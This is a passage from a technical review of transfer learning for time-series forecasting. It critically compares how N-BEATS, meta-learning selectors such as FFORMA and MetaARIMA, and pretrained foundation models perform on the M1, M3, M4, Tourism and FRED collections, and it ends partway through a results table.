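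Seasonality probably contributed to DeepAR's failure on Tourism, but the two networks differ in too many other ways to tell how much. A better-controlled test would train several architectures on the same source dataset, with similar tuning and ensembles of the same size.

### Does adaptation explain the transfer?

To test their adaptation argument, Oreshkin and colleagues trained N-BEATS on M4 with different numbers of blocks.

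| Version trained on M4 | M3 (sMAPE) | Tourism (MAPE) |
|---|---|---|
| One block | 12.60 | 20.40 |
| Many blocks, same weights | 12.44 | 18.82 |
| Many blocks, different weights | 12.40 | 18.91 |

Repeating the same block improved the forecasts by about 1% on M3 and 8% on Tourism. The repeated blocks add no weights, so extra weights can't explain the gain. Giving each block its own weights made little further difference. This supports the view that repeated subtraction is useful, especially on Tourism, which differs more from M4 than M3 does.

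The experiment is weaker evidence that repetition works by adapting the network to unfamiliar data, because repeating a block also makes the network deeper, which might help just as much on new series from M4. The experiment measured only transferred forecasts, so it can't rule out that explanation. If extra blocks improved forecasts much more on Tourism than on M4, the case for adaptation would be considerably stronger.

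An N-BEATS network with one block has no second block to receive the remainder, so the proposed mechanism cannot operate. The one-block network still beat Theta on M3 (13.01%) and Tourism (20.88%). Most of what N-BEATS transfers must therefore come from a fixed function learned on M4, and repeated blocks only improve on it.

With shared weights, accuracy improved up to about 30 blocks and then got slightly worse. Oreshkin and colleagues suggest that the network starts to overfit the individual series, as a local method might if it had too many parameters. The decline fits their theory, but it could also occur because very deep networks can be harder to train. The benefit of shared weights also depends on the source dataset. After training on FRED, N-BEATS had an error of 19.94% on Tourism with shared weights and 19.46% without them.

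Van Ness, Shen and colleagues (2023) ran a harder test in *Cross-Frequency Time Series Meta-Forecasting*. They trained networks on synthetic, noisy sine waves with one range of periods and tested them on waves with another. For example, a network might train on cycles of 10 to 15 steps and then forecast cycles of 20 to 25. The network received 120 past values of each series, enough to cover several complete cycles.

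In all 12 combinations of ranges, N-BEATS had larger errors than a flat forecast at the average of the past values. An LSTM, a recurrent network similar to DeepAR, beat the flat forecast in only three. The LSTM tended to repeat a cycle length from its training data, even when the input clearly had a longer one.

A clean wave with a different period should have been an easy case if N-BEATS could adjust freely to each new series, so this result limits the adaptation argument. The training data were much narrower than M4, so a network trained on a wide range of periods might do better. The result also helps explain why N-BEATS transferred well from M4 to Tourism. Both collections have seasons of 12 months and four quarters, so in that test N-BEATS never had to forecast a seasonal period that was missing from its training data.

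Van Ness and colleagues also designed a network to forecast series with periods absent from its training data. During training, a second network learns to predict the period from some of the first network's internal values, while the first is trained to forecast accurately and make the period hard to predict from those values. The new network had the lowest average error in all 12 artificial tests, though in one it barely beat the flat forecast.

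They then held out each of four real datasets in turn: monthly tourism, quarterly tourism, hourly electricity and daily Uber trips. The table gives the total absolute error divided by the sum of the actual values.

| Dataset held out | Flat forecast | LSTM | New network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tourism monthly | 0.312 | 0.296 | 0.226 |
| Tourism quarterly | 0.229 | 0.190 | 0.178 |

The new network clearly beats a flat forecast on monthly data, but a flat forecast is a weak baseline for series with such strong seasonality. A comparison with the seasonal naive forecast would have been more informative.

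Van Ness and colleagues trained N-BEATS either on one dataset with the target's frequency or on all four datasets together. Training on all four raised its error on each of three further targets, by 5% to 22%. Adding more series can make transfer worse if their seasonal periods differ from the target's.

### FRED and the limits of similarity

N-BEATS transferred less well to both M3 and Tourism when trained on FRED than when trained on M4, even though FRED has twice as many monthly series and should be an excellent source for economic forecasting.

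On Tourism, training on FRED worked less well for the monthly data. On the quarterly data, N-BEATS had a lower error after training on FRED (14.47%) than after training on M4 (14.66%) or on Tourism itself (14.78%). One possible reason for the monthly result is that statistical agencies often publish monthly economic series with the seasonal pattern already removed, which would leave a network with little seasonality to learn from. But agencies adjust quarterly series too, so this explanation doesn't fit the quarterly results.

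Overlap between the collections does not fully explain the 11.70% error on M4. A search for exact matches found only 232 sequences common to M4 and FRED, too few to noticeably change an average over 100,000 series. The network did worst on M4's weekly, daily and hourly series, where its error was 34% higher than that of N-BEATS trained on M4. Oreshkin and colleagues had trained it on monthly FRED data for all three frequencies.

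They also tested transfer in the other direction, from M4 to FRED.

| sMAPE on FRED | Yearly | Quarterly | Monthly | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-BEATS trained on FRED | 15.79 | 13.27 | 4.79 | 11.49 |
| N-BEATS trained on M4 | 15.00 | 13.36 | 6.10 | 11.60 |
| Theta | 16.50 | 14.24 | 5.35 | 12.20 |
| Naive forecast | 16.59 | 14.86 | 6.59 | 12.79 |

On average, the transferred network was only 1% worse than the one trained on FRED and clearly better than Theta. On monthly series, however, it was 27% worse than the network trained on FRED and 14% worse than Theta. The average gap is small because nearly half of FRED's series are yearly, and the transferred network was the most accurate method on those.

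This is an important exception to the good transfer between economic collections, even though M4 and FRED share a broad subject and a sampling interval, and M4 has 48,000 monthly series to train on. In this case, a firm with monthly economic data would have forecast more accurately with Theta. Before relying on a transferred network, it makes sense to test it against Theta on the last year or two of the firm's own data.

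### Hourly electricity and traffic

Oreshkin and colleagues also trained N-BEATS on the 414 hourly series in M4 and applied it to hourly electricity and traffic data. The table compares N-BEATS with the best of ARIMA, ETS and Theta on each split. Using the best result favours these local methods slightly, because a forecaster would not know in advance which of them was best. Errors are again given as a fraction of the sum of the actual values.

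| Target and split | N-BEATS trained on target | N-BEATS trained on M4 | Best local method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity, split 1 | 0.067 | 0.094 | 0.067 |
| Electricity, split 2 | 0.067 | 0.092 | 0.068 |
| Electricity, last 7 days | 0.178 | 0.178 | 0.190 |
| Traffic, split 1 | 0.114 | 0.147 | 0.145 |
| Traffic, split 2 | 0.230 | 0.245 | 0.500 |
| Traffic, last 7 days | 0.111 | 0.156 | 0.153 |

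The transferred network was clearly worse than the best local method in two of the six tests, clearly better in one, and fairly close in the other three. That is a good result for a network trained on so few series, but the gaps are much larger than on M3 or Tourism. In three tests, its error was about 40% higher than after training on the target data, and in a fourth it was 29% higher.

Training on the monthly FRED series, stretched to a 24-step season, worked about as well as training on M4 for two of the electricity splits, but gave errors 45% to 77% higher on traffic. Matching the length of the seasonal cycle is apparently not enough if its shape differs from that of the target data.

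### Replications and the choice of training settings

Chatigny and colleagues repeated the transfer from M4 with three training set-ups. Oreshkin was one of the researchers, so the replication was not fully independent. The table shows the results for the general version of N-BEATS.

| Set-up | M3 (sMAPE) | Tourism (MAPE) |
|---|---|---|
| Original M4 networks | 12.72 | 24.14 |
| Networks trained for the target's horizon | 12.67 | 20.16 |
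| Target's horizon, with training examples from further back | 12.36 | 18.90 |

The last set-up closely reproduces the published results. But the same architecture trained on the same source collection can do worse on Tourism than Theta (20.88%) or even the seasonal naive forecast (21.25%).

Matching the horizon accounts for about four of the five points between the best and worst Tourism results. The original monthly networks forecast only 18 months, so Chatigny and colleagues had to feed the networks' forecasts back in as input to reach 24 months. Matching the horizon made little difference on M3 because its horizons are mostly the same as M4's.

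The rest of the improvement probably comes from older data. The second set-up took its yearly, quarterly and monthly training examples from only the last 1.5 horizons of each history, which is three years for a 24-month horizon. The third went back ten horizons, or 20 years. Chatigny and colleagues say the third set-up also trained for longer, but their listed settings give N-BEATS 15,000 training steps for these series in both set-ups. Twenty years of data contain more kinds of growth and decline than three, and this may matter more on a new collection than on M4.

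No set-up was best for every target. On electricity and traffic, the original M4 networks were slightly more accurate than the others. Scaling the inputs also made the full N-BEATS ensemble less accurate on M4, raising its OWA from 0.793 to 0.806, although Oreshkin and colleagues had found no significant loss. Someone who tuned a network only for accuracy on M4 might therefore leave out the scaling and the older data, both of which help it on other datasets.

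Chatigny and colleagues added the prices of 321 investment funds and market indexes, which they considered a worst case. They scored the forecasts by OWA, which is 1 for the naive forecast.

| | Daily | Weekly | Monthly |
|---|---|---|---|
| N-BEATS trained on M4 | 1.165 | 1.078 | 0.963 |
| Theta | 0.995 | 0.993 | 0.913 |
| ARIMA | 1.041 | 1.059 | 0.891 |

On daily and weekly prices, N-BEATS was less accurate than repeating the last price, even though about a quarter of the series in M4 are financial. Prices like these are nearly impossible to predict from their own past, and the network seems to have extended patterns that were only noise. But it was much faster than Theta and ARIMA. It produced 1.2 million daily forecasts in 24 minutes, while Theta took about four hours and ARIMA more than three days, though these times exclude the training on M4.

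### Monthly series from M3 and M4

Solís and Calvo-Valverde (2022), in *Performance of Deep learning models with transfer learning for multiple-step-ahead forecasts*, trained networks on either 1,000 M4 series or the 1,428 monthly series in M3, then used them to forecast the same 1,000 other monthly series from M4. Before forecasting, they adjusted only the last layer of each network, separately for each target series, using that series' history. N-BEATS was not adjusted at all.

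The table shows MAPE for forecasts of 12 months. The last column is for networks trained from scratch on each target series alone.

| Network | Source: other M4 series | Source: M3 | No transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 13.1 | 13.3 | 16.7 |
| Temporal convolutional network | 13.1 | 13.9 | 20.0 |
| Convolutional network | 14.0 | 13.4 | 21.9 |

Training on M3 instead of M4 made little difference, and one network did better with M3. This is evidence that monthly series in M3 and M4 are close substitutes as training data. The results also show that networks do badly when trained on only one short series.

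The networks also beat Theta (15.6%) and ETS (16.9%), but this comparison looks unfair. Theta's error was 15.9% for forecasts one month ahead and 15.6% for 12 months ahead. Errors normally grow with the horizon, so Theta probably made all its forecasts from the start of the test period, while the networks received new observations as the test went on. Solís and Calvo-Valverde also report each network's results for its best input length, an advantage Theta did not have. The comparison between sources is much less affected, because the same procedure applied to both.

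### Language models as forecasters

More recent papers test transfer between M3 and M4 with networks built from language models. *One Fits All* (Zhou, Niu and colleagues, 2023) started this line of work with GPT-2, a model trained to predict text. The system normalises the input window and cuts it into patches of neighbouring values. A new input layer converts each patch into the kind of vector GPT-2 normally receives for a piece of text. The first few layers of GPT-2 process these vectors, and a new output layer produces the forecast.

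Training on time series changes the input and output layers and a few small components, but most of GPT-2's weights stay frozen. Zhou and colleagues argue that the frozen weights perform a general operation similar to principal component analysis, which finds the main directions in which data vary. If so, training on text could produce weights that are also useful for numerical data.

When the system was trained and tested on M4, its sMAPE was 11.99%, the same as that of the best single statistical method in the M4 competition. N-BEATS did slightly better, with 11.85% in the same table.

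The results for transfer from M3 to M4 are weaker. *One-for-All* (2026), which adapts a pretrained language model with fewer trainable parameters, reports an average sMAPE of 13.27%, compared with 13.55% for the GPT-2 system and 15.01% for TimesNet, a network with no language model. The OWA formula and the M4 scores that Zhou and colleagues report imply an sMAPE of roughly 13.5% for Naive2, the seasonally adjusted naive forecast. If the averages use the same weights, *One-for-All* was only slightly better than Naive2, the GPT-2 system was about level with it, and TimesNet was clearly worse.

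M3 is a small collection to train on when the test set is as large and varied as M4, so poor results are not surprising. But even *One-for-All* does much worse than the best single statistical method in M4, and that method doesn't need to be trained on another collection.

These papers often emphasise gains over other neural networks. *Closing the Loop* (2026) reports the lowest sMAPE in seven of eight transfers between frequency groups of M3 and M4, ahead of the GPT-2 system and several other networks. *Multi-scale hypergraph meets LLMs* reports an average sMAPE reduction of more than 10%. The size of such a gain depends heavily on the baseline. *One-for-All*'s error is 12% lower than TimesNet's but only 2% lower than the GPT-2 system's. Theta and Naive2 would be better baselines, since a transferred network that can't beat them has little practical use.

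Good scores also do not show that training on text helps. *Towards Foundation Time Series Model* reports that a network with no language model, trained only on artificial series, often beat well-known architectures trained on M3 when both forecast M4. To show that training on text improved the forecasts, researchers would need to replace GPT-2's weights with random ones in the same system, train both versions on the same source and compare their forecasts on the same target.

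## Transferring the choice of method instead of the trained forecaster

A trained network's fixed parameters can work badly on a new collection, as DeepAR's did on monthly Tourism data. Another approach learns from the source collection only which method tends to suit which kind of series. The chosen method's parameters still come from fitting it to each target series' own history.

### How a selector works

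A selector is a model that outputs a choice of method, or weights for several methods, instead of a forecast. Most studies build and use one in four steps:

1. Hold back the last values of each source series, forecast them with every candidate method and record the errors.
2. Describe the rest of each series by a fixed list of numbers, called features, such as the strength of its trend.
3. Train the selector to predict from the features which methods will have low errors.
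4. Compute the same features for a target series, apply the selector, and fit the method it picks to the target's history.

Features make series of different lengths and units comparable. A common one is seasonal strength:

$$\max\left(0,\; 1-\frac{\text{Var}(r)}{\text{Var}(x)}\right)$$

Here $x$ is the series without its trend, and $r$ is what remains after also removing the seasonal pattern. A simple way to remove the trend from the two-year hotel series in the worked example is to subtract each year's average, which leaves values with a variance of about 991. Subtracting each quarter's average from those values leaves a variance of about 1.6, so the seasonal strength is 0.998, close to the maximum of 1.

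A selector might learn from M4 that seasonal methods do better when this number is high. The same rule would apply to a Tourism series, even one with larger seasonal swings than almost any in M4.

### Picking one method or combining several

*Meta-learning how to forecast time series* (Talagala, Hyndman and Athanasopoulos, 2018) introduced FFORMS, which picks one forecasting method for each series using a random forest, a large set of decision trees that vote on which method to use. On series from M1 and M3, its forecasts were about as accurate as those of several benchmarks and common automatic methods. Its main advantage was that the slow part, training the selector, is done before forecasts are needed.

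Montero-Manso, Athanasopoulos and colleagues (2020), in *FFORMA*, replaced the single choice with a weighted combination, the method that came second in M4. Montero-Manso (2018), in *Methodology*, describes the version they submitted. It combines nine methods, including ARIMA, ETS, Theta, the two naive forecasts and a small neural network. From 42 features of a series, a set of decision trees produces one score $z_i$ for each method, and the scores become weights that add up to 1:

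$$w_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Training minimises the weighted average of the methods' errors, $\sum_i w_i\,\text{OWA}_i$, over all the series. This is simpler than minimising the error of the combined forecast, but it does not reward combining methods that tend to miss in opposite directions, even though their errors partly cancel out. Suppose a hotel sells 100 thousand nights and two equally weighted methods forecast 96 and 108 thousand. Their errors average 6 thousand, but the combined forecast of 102 thousand misses by only 2 thousand.

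Montero-Manso and colleagues trained and tested FFORMA on the same M4 series. They held back the last part of each series' history, trained the weights on those values, and then forecast the competition's test period. Their software package, which Montero-Manso, Talagala and colleagues (2018) describe in *M4metalearning*, includes the trained weighting model so that others can apply it to new datasets, but the M4 score doesn't measure how well it would work on them.

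In *FFORMPP*, Talagala, Li and Kang (2019) trained a selector on M1 and M3 and tested it on M4. The selector predicts the error of each candidate method, and the forecaster can then use the method with the lowest predicted error or combine several. Because a selector depends on how well its training series represent the new ones, they added simulated series to the two small collections. The forecasts were about as accurate as those of other selection and combination methods, which is a good result given that the selector was trained on only about 4,000 real series and M4 contains 100,000.

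In *Selective Time Series Forecasting via Metalearning*, the decision transferred between collections is whether to accept a forecast. A model predicts which forecasts will have large errors, so that the forecaster can reject them and perhaps ask an expert instead.

### How MetaARIMA chooses an ARIMA model

*MetaARIMA*, by Cerqueira and colleagues, uses a selector to choose among configurations of a single method, ARIMA. A configuration sets how many past values, differences and past errors the model includes and, for seasonal data, the same three numbers for the seasonal terms. MetaARIMA allows zero to four past values, zero to four past errors and at most one difference, and each seasonal term is either present or absent. That makes 5 × 5 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 400 configurations for monthly and quarterly series, and 50 for yearly series, which have no seasonal terms.

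Cerqueira and colleagues fitted every configuration to every yearly, quarterly and monthly series in M4, about 30 million fits in total. For each series, they labelled the configurations whose errors were in the lowest quarter, because many configurations are almost equally accurate on a given series and which one comes first is largely luck.

The 400 yes-or-no labels overlap heavily, since similar configurations tend to do well on the same series. Principal component analysis compresses them into 50 numbers, or 15 for yearly data. A set of decision trees predicts these numbers from 42 features of the kind FFORMA uses. Reversing the compression then gives a score for each configuration. Each frequency has its own selector.

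For a new series, MetaARIMA draws up a shortlist of 25 configurations. The highest-scoring one goes first. After that, the method repeatedly adds the configuration $c$ with the highest value of

$$0.75\,\hat{t}_c - 0.25\,\max_{s \in S} R_{s,c}$$

where $\hat{t}_c$ is its predicted score, $S$ is the shortlist so far and $R_{s,c}$ is the correlation between the errors of $s$ and $c$ on M4. Suppose one configuration has a score of 0.70 but a correlation of 0.95 with something already on the list, and another has a score of 0.60 and a highest correlation of 0.40. Their values are 0.29 and 0.35, so the second one joins the list. If the first choice turns out to be wrong for a series, a near-copy would probably be wrong as well.

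The last step, called successive halving, uses only the target series. The average monthly series in M3 has 105 values of history after Cerqueira and colleagues remove a 12-month test period. MetaARIMA fits all 25 candidates to the latest 48 months and keeps the best 12. It fits those to the latest 96 months and keeps six, then uses the whole history to cut the six to three and the three to one. It compares candidates by AICc, which measures how closely a model fits the history and adds a penalty for extra parameters.

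### Results on M1, M3 and Tourism

Cerqueira and colleagues applied the M4 selectors to the three target collections without retraining. The table gives MASE. "Automatic" means that software chose the version of the method for each series.

| Target group | MetaARIMA | Automatic ARIMA | Automatic ETS | Automatic Theta | Seasonal naive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 monthly | 0.871 | 0.916 | 0.906 | 0.923 | 1.123 |
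| M1 quarterly | 1.703 | 1.688 | 1.661 | 1.667 | 2.078 |
| M1 yearly | 3.820 | 3.791 | 3.957 | 3.659 | 4.894 |
| M3 monthly | 0.714 | 0.737 | 0.723 | 0.724 | 1.002 |
| M3 quarterly | 1.140 | 1.233 | 1.144 | 1.119 | 1.425 |
| M3 yearly | 3.090 | 3.131 | 2.695 | 2.610 | 3.172 |
| Tourism monthly | 1.166 | 1.217 | 1.257 | 1.435 | 1.344 |
| Tourism quarterly | 1.495 | 1.618 | 1.599 | 1.648 | 1.699 |
| Tourism yearly | 3.477 | 3.635 | 3.630 | 3.448 | 3.792 |
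| Average rank | 2.0 | 3.22 | 2.44 | 2.44 | 6.0 |

MetaARIMA beat automatic ARIMA in seven of the nine groups and lost by less than 1% in the other two, M1 quarterly and M1 yearly. Its error was 1% to 8% lower on M3 and 4% to 8% lower on Tourism. The gains were at least as large on Tourism even though its series differ much more from M4's than M3's do, probably because only the configuration comes from M4. Once the selector includes a seasonal term, ARIMA estimates the size of the seasonal effect from the Tourism series itself.

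This isn't a measure of the generalization gap, however, which would require a second selector trained on Tourism.

MetaARIMA was less dominant than its average rank suggests. Theta had a lower error in five of the nine groups, including all three yearly ones. Theta's average rank is worse mainly because it came fourth on quarterly and fifth on monthly Tourism data, where even the seasonal naive forecast beat it. MetaARIMA beat ETS more consistently, with a lower error in seven groups.

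On M3's yearly series, MetaARIMA's error was 18% higher than Theta's. Cerqueira and colleagues suggest that 50 configurations leave the selector little to gain, that short series give it little information, and that exponential smoothing may suit yearly data better. The last explanation seems the strongest, because automatic ARIMA could choose from a wider range of models, including those with two differences, and still did slightly worse than MetaARIMA. A selector restricted to ARIMA can't switch to Theta when ARIMA is the wrong method, whereas FFORMA can give Theta most of the weight.

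### How much the knowledge from M4 contributes

MetaARIMA differs from automatic ARIMA in its search procedure and in its use of M4, so the gains could come from either. Tests on the monthly and quarterly groups suggest that what it learned from M4 matters. Accuracy improved as the shortlist grew from five configurations to about 30, then slowly got worse. A shortlist of all 400 would leave the choice entirely to AICc, so the decline means that the M4 selector was excluding configurations that fit the history well but forecast badly. Forecasts were very poor when Cerqueira and colleagues built the shortlist for variety alone, without the predicted scores.

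These tests don't show whether the features are useful. The selector might have learned from M4 only that some configurations are good in general, in which case using the same shortlist for every series would work just as well. The study doesn't test this. Its fixed ARIMA models have no seasonal terms, which makes them easy to beat on monthly data. A fairer baseline would have been the configuration with the best average rank on the monthly series. That configuration uses one past value, one difference, one past error and one seasonal lag.

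The final choice uses AICc, but AICc values are not strictly comparable between models with different numbers of differences, because differencing changes the data that a model has to fit. Automatic ARIMA avoids most of this problem by first choosing the number of differences with a separate statistical test. Even so, successive halving worked better than scoring all 25 candidates on the full history, perhaps because its first rounds use only recent data.

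Cerqueira and colleagues probably didn't tune the settings to the test data. They used a shortlist of 25 and labelled the best quarter of configurations, but a shortlist of 30 did better in their own tests, as did labelling the best half.

They also report that MetaARIMA processes far less data when choosing a model. On M3's monthly series it needed 4.8 million observations, compared with 14.1 million for automatic ARIMA, counting an observation each time a model uses it. The automatic ARIMA figure is exactly 94 times the number of observations in the histories, so the calculation treats automatic ARIMA as trying 94 configurations on every series. A stepwise search normally stops once no neighbouring configuration is better, and 94 is probably its upper limit, so the real saving is likely to be smaller. The comparison also leaves out the 30 million fits on M4 used to train the selector, though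 a new user can download it already trained.

### Comparison with foundation models

Cerqueira and colleagues also compared MetaARIMA with Chronos-2, Moirai-2 and TimesFM. These are foundation models, which are large networks pretrained on many datasets. They applied all three without retraining.

| MASE | MetaARIMA | Chronos-2 | Moirai-2 | TimesFM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 monthly | 0.871 | 0.867 | 0.882 | 0.899 |
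| M3 monthly | 0.714 | 0.693 | 0.694 | 0.723 |
| Tourism monthly | 1.166 | 1.166 | 1.250 | 1.359 |

The foundation model Chronos-2 was the most accurate on M1 and M3, but by only 0.5% and 3%. On Tourism it tied with MetaARIMA, an ordinary ARIMA model with a well-chosen configuration, while TimesFM did slightly worse than the seasonal naive forecast (1.344). Cerqueira and colleagues conclude that MetaARIMA outperforms both Moirai-2 and TimesFM, but Moirai-2 was more accurate on M3.

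The comparison covers only monthly series, where MetaARIMA had the lowest error of all the classical methods. A foundation model might have a larger lead on yearly series, where Theta was more accurate than MetaARIMA each time.

Cerqueira and colleagues also forecast only 12 months ahead, which may favour ARIMA over the foundation models if local methods are again strongest at short horizons. MetaARIMA might no longer match Chronos-2 for a company that plans two years ahead.

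### Independence and unfamiliar data

Cerqueira and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, M4 is independent of M1, M3 and Tourism, but they did not test this. As a precaution, they discarded the test part of every M4 series. That would not help if M4 contained a longer copy of a target series, because the target's test period could then be in the part of the M4 series they kept. The search by Oreshkin and colleagues offers some reassurance for M3 and Tourism, but only about exact copies.

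Overlap would probably matter less here than for a neural network. The selector receives 42 features and learns which configurations did well, so it has little opportunity to memorise a particular series' future values. A few duplicates among 48,000 monthly series would hardly change its choices.

A bigger concern is data unlike anything in M4. Cerqueira and colleagues warn that the selector may choose badly for financial series or for intermittent demand. The risk is clearer for intermittent demand, because M4 contains no zeros and so the selector could not learn which configurations suit such series. They recommend retraining it on data from the new domain, but that again requires fitting hundreds of configurations to every training series.

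New methods cause a similar difficulty. A selector like MetaARIMA can score only the configurations in its training records, so adding another means running that configuration on the source collection and retraining the selector. *Estimating Time Series Foundation Model Transferability via In-Context Learning* (2025) describes selection that works for both unseen models and unseen datasets as an open challenge. The practical problem is growing because developers keep releasing new foundation models that forecasters have to choose among.

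## Models pretrained on outside data and tested on all the collections

Developers of foundation models have claimed much larger gains over local methods than N-BEATS achieved when trained on M4 and tested on M3 or Tourism. Olivares and colleagues summarise the claims two groups published in 2024 for their models, Moirai and Chronos.

| Claimed reduction in error | Against Theta | Against ARIMA | Against ETS |
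|---|---|---|---|
| Moirai | 38% | 36% | 35% |
| Chronos | 47% | 35% | 47% |

The Moirai figures are for normalised absolute error on the Monash archive, which contains M3, M4 and Tourism. The Chronos figures are for sCRPS over 27 equally weighted datasets. Gains this large are surprising because N-BEATS, even when trained on M4 itself, had an sMAPE only 7% below that of the best single statistical method in the M4 competition.

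Olivares and colleagues found that Moirai's error was 94% lower than that of ETS on M4's hourly series and 77% higher on quarterly Tourism. They suspect a problem with the statistical baselines. That seems likely for the hourly data, where ETS's error was about 17 times Moirai's. ETS might do that badly if it ignored the daily cycle.

The overall result also depends on the averaging method. If those two groups were the whole benchmark, the mean of the two percentage changes would be a gain of 8%. The geometric mean of the error ratios, which some benchmarks use, would be √(0.06 × 1.77) = 0.33, a gain of 67%.

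Both models had also trained on some of the benchmark data, so Olivares and colleagues designed a test that kept all of it out of training.

### Pretraining on retail data

The researchers' main source is 1.58 billion proprietary retail demand series from convenience stores, grocery shops, delivery services and a large retail platform. The series are short. None covers much more than six years, and the monthly ones have at most 58 values. They also added artificial series.

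They trained four architectures on these data:

- N-BEATS;
- MQCNN, a convolutional network that forecasts several quantiles at once;
- PatchTST, a transformer that reads the history in patches of 16 values;
- ChronosBolt, a transformer from the Chronos family.

All four used the same type of loss, and each network trained on all frequencies together. The researchers adjusted only the learning rate and the number of training steps, and averaged the results of five runs.

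The local methods were automatic ARIMA and an average of ARIMA, ETS, Theta and complex exponential smoothing (a relative of ETS). To get a distribution from the average, Olivares and colleagues took the mean of the four forecasts and the mean of their variances. They assume the four methods' errors are independent, in which case the variance should be a quarter of that. But methods that forecast the same series tend to err in the same direction, so the wider distribution is probably more realistic.

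The tests covered 15 frequency groups from M1, M3, M4 and Tourism, but not M4's hourly series. The table gives the sCRPS for eight of the groups.

| Group | ARIMA | Four-method average | Best pretrained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| M3 monthly | 0.098 | 0.095 | 0.104 (ChronosBolt) |
| M3 yearly | 0.156 | 0.144 | 0.127 (N-BEATS) |
| M4 daily | 0.024 | 0.024 | 0.019 (ChronosBolt) |
| M4 monthly | 0.096 | 0.096 | 0.095 (PatchTST) |
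| M4 yearly | 0.125 | 0.115 | 0.121 (PatchTST) |
| Tourism monthly | 0.091 | 0.082 | 0.122 (MQCNN) |
| Tourism quarterly | 0.099 | 0.075 | 0.116 (MQCNN) |
| Tourism yearly | 0.128 | 0.145 | 0.116 (N-BEATS) |

The best pretrained network had an error 49% higher than the four-method average on monthly Tourism data and 55% higher on quarterly data. On the monthly data, the other three networks had more than twice the best network's error. But on yearly data, N-BEATS beat both local methods.

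### Do the tables support the headline?

Olivares and colleagues conclude that the statistical methods were ahead by 8.2% in sCRPS and 20% in MASE, and had the lowest sCRPS in 11 of the 15 groups. The results in their tables are more mixed.

A pretrained network had a lower sCRPS than both local methods in at least six groups, so the local methods led in at most nine. In three of those six groups, the difference was 0.002 or less, which is too small to matter.

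The 8.2% figure seems to depend on a column headed "Best", which is meant to give the best pretrained network's score. Weighting that column by the number of series gives a gap of about 8%. But the column lists 0.133 for yearly M4 data, while PatchTST scored 0.121. Using the networks' lowest scores in the table for M4's yearly, monthly and daily groups reduces the gap to less than 3%. This slightly favours the networks, because a forecaster would not know in advance which of the four to use for each group.

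In an appendix, Olivares and colleagues write that the neural networks never had the lowest MASE in any group, but in their table a pretrained network has a lower MASE than both local methods in at least ten of the 15 groups. In nine of those, that network is PatchTST. Weighted by the number of series, PatchTST's average MASE is 0.778, compared with 0.821 for the four-method average. With equal weight for each group, PatchTST is about 1% worse. Neither result is close to a 20% lead for the statistical methods.

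The appendix text probably describes an earlier set of results. For example, it lists MQCNN's MASE on quarterly Tourism data as 1.332, while the table lists 0.843.

The table may contain mistakes as well. N-BEATS has exactly the same MASE and standard deviation on yearly M1 data as on yearly Tourism data, which looks like a copying error. On yearly M3 data, PatchTST and N-BEATS have almost the same sCRPS, but PatchTST's MASE is 16% lower. This could happen if PatchTST's central forecasts were good and its distributions poor, but the discrepancy is a reason to rely more on the sCRPS results.

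The experiment is good evidence that pretrained models don't have a general advantage of 35% or more, but it doesn't show that they are generally worse than statistical methods. They fail most clearly on seasonal Tourism data.

### Why the networks did badly on seasonal Tourism data

The networks did well on yearly Tourism data, so the difference in subject between retail and tourism is not enough to explain the failure. The monthly and quarterly groups differ from the yearly group in their strong seasonal pattern, which also caused problems for DeepAR when it was transferred from M4 to Tourism.

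The retail data may have been poorly suited to learning such patterns. Forecasting 24 months of a 58-month series leaves only 34 months as input, which is less than three yearly cycles. The average monthly Tourism series has more than 20 years of history.

Mixing frequencies could have made this worse. A yearly cycle takes 12 steps in monthly data, about 52 in weekly data and 365 in daily data. N-BEATS received only 48 past values, too few to cover a full yearly cycle in a daily or weekly series. Training a network on the monthly retail series alone would have shown how much harm the mixing did, but Olivares and colleagues didn't do this.

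N-BEATS was more accurate than ForecastPro on monthly Tourism data after training on M4's monthly series. It was trained on a more suitable source and on a single frequency, so the result doesn't show how much each one mattered. But it is evidence against the idea that pretrained networks are bound to fail on Tourism.

Released foundation models provide some further evidence. Google's TimesFM scored 0.085 on monthly Tourism data in the same experiment, close to the four-method average, and 0.070 on quarterly data, slightly better than the average. *Zero-shot Forecasting by Simulation Alone* reports that its training data included M4 but not Tourism. The monthly result is somewhat uncertain, because *MetaARIMA* reports that TimesFM did slightly worse than the seasonal naive forecast on the same series at a shorter horizon.

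The small released version of ChronosBolt, whose training data included M4, scored 0.155 on monthly Tourism data, while the version that Olivares and colleagues trained on retail data scored 0.194. The comparison is rough, because the two networks differ in size and the retail version was slightly better on quarterly data. Still, the retail version's worse monthly score seems more likely to reflect a poor match between its training data and seasonal monthly series than a general failure of pretraining.

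### Training on simulated data alone

In the retail experiment, adding artificial series improved the sCRPS of N-BEATS by 7%, from 0.116 to 0.108. Olivares and colleagues conclude that the choice of data mattered more than the architecture. Their main results don't support this very well, because networks trained on the same data scored from 0.122 to 0.211 on monthly Tourism series.

*Zero-shot Forecasting by Simulation Alone* (January 2026) uses no real training data. Its simulator, SarSim0, generates the training series from ARIMA models with seasonal terms.

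Choosing ARIMA coefficients at random does not work, because many of the resulting series explode. If each value is 1.2 times the previous one, the series grows about 80-million-fold in 100 steps. SarSim0 avoids this by choosing the roots of the model's equation instead of its coefficients. Write $L$ for a shift back by one step, so that $Ly_t = y_{t-1}$. Roots of 0.5 and 0.8 give

$$(1-0.5L)(1-0.8L)\,y_t = \varepsilon_t \quad\Longrightarrow\quad y_t = 1.3\,y_{t-1} - 0.4\,y_{t-2} + \varepsilon_t$$

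One coefficient is larger than 1, but the effect of each random shock $\varepsilon_t$ still fades because both roots are smaller than 1 in absolute value. SarSim0 draws ordinary roots with absolute values of at most 0.9. It then adds up the values over time and across seasons to create trends and lasting seasonal patterns. The seasonal period can be up to 52 steps.

Many real series have two cycles. A hotel may be busiest at weekends, with larger weekend peaks in summer. To imitate this, SarSim0 sometimes combines a fast series $b_t$ with a slow one $e_t$, scaled to lie between −1 and 1:

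$$y_t = (1+\omega e_t)\,b_t$$

With $\omega = 0.5$, the fast pattern is 1.5 times its normal size when the slow series peaks and half its normal size at the low point. In other cases SarSim0 adds the two series. A final step can add irregular noise, including bursts and long runs of zeros.

The researchers generated about a billion series during training, so they never had to store them. Training N-BEATS took about 16 hours on eight GPUs. The next table shows averages over M1, M3, M4 and Tourism, weighted by dataset size, so they mostly reflect M4, the largest of the four.

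| Method | Training data | sCRPS | MASE |
|---|---|---|---|
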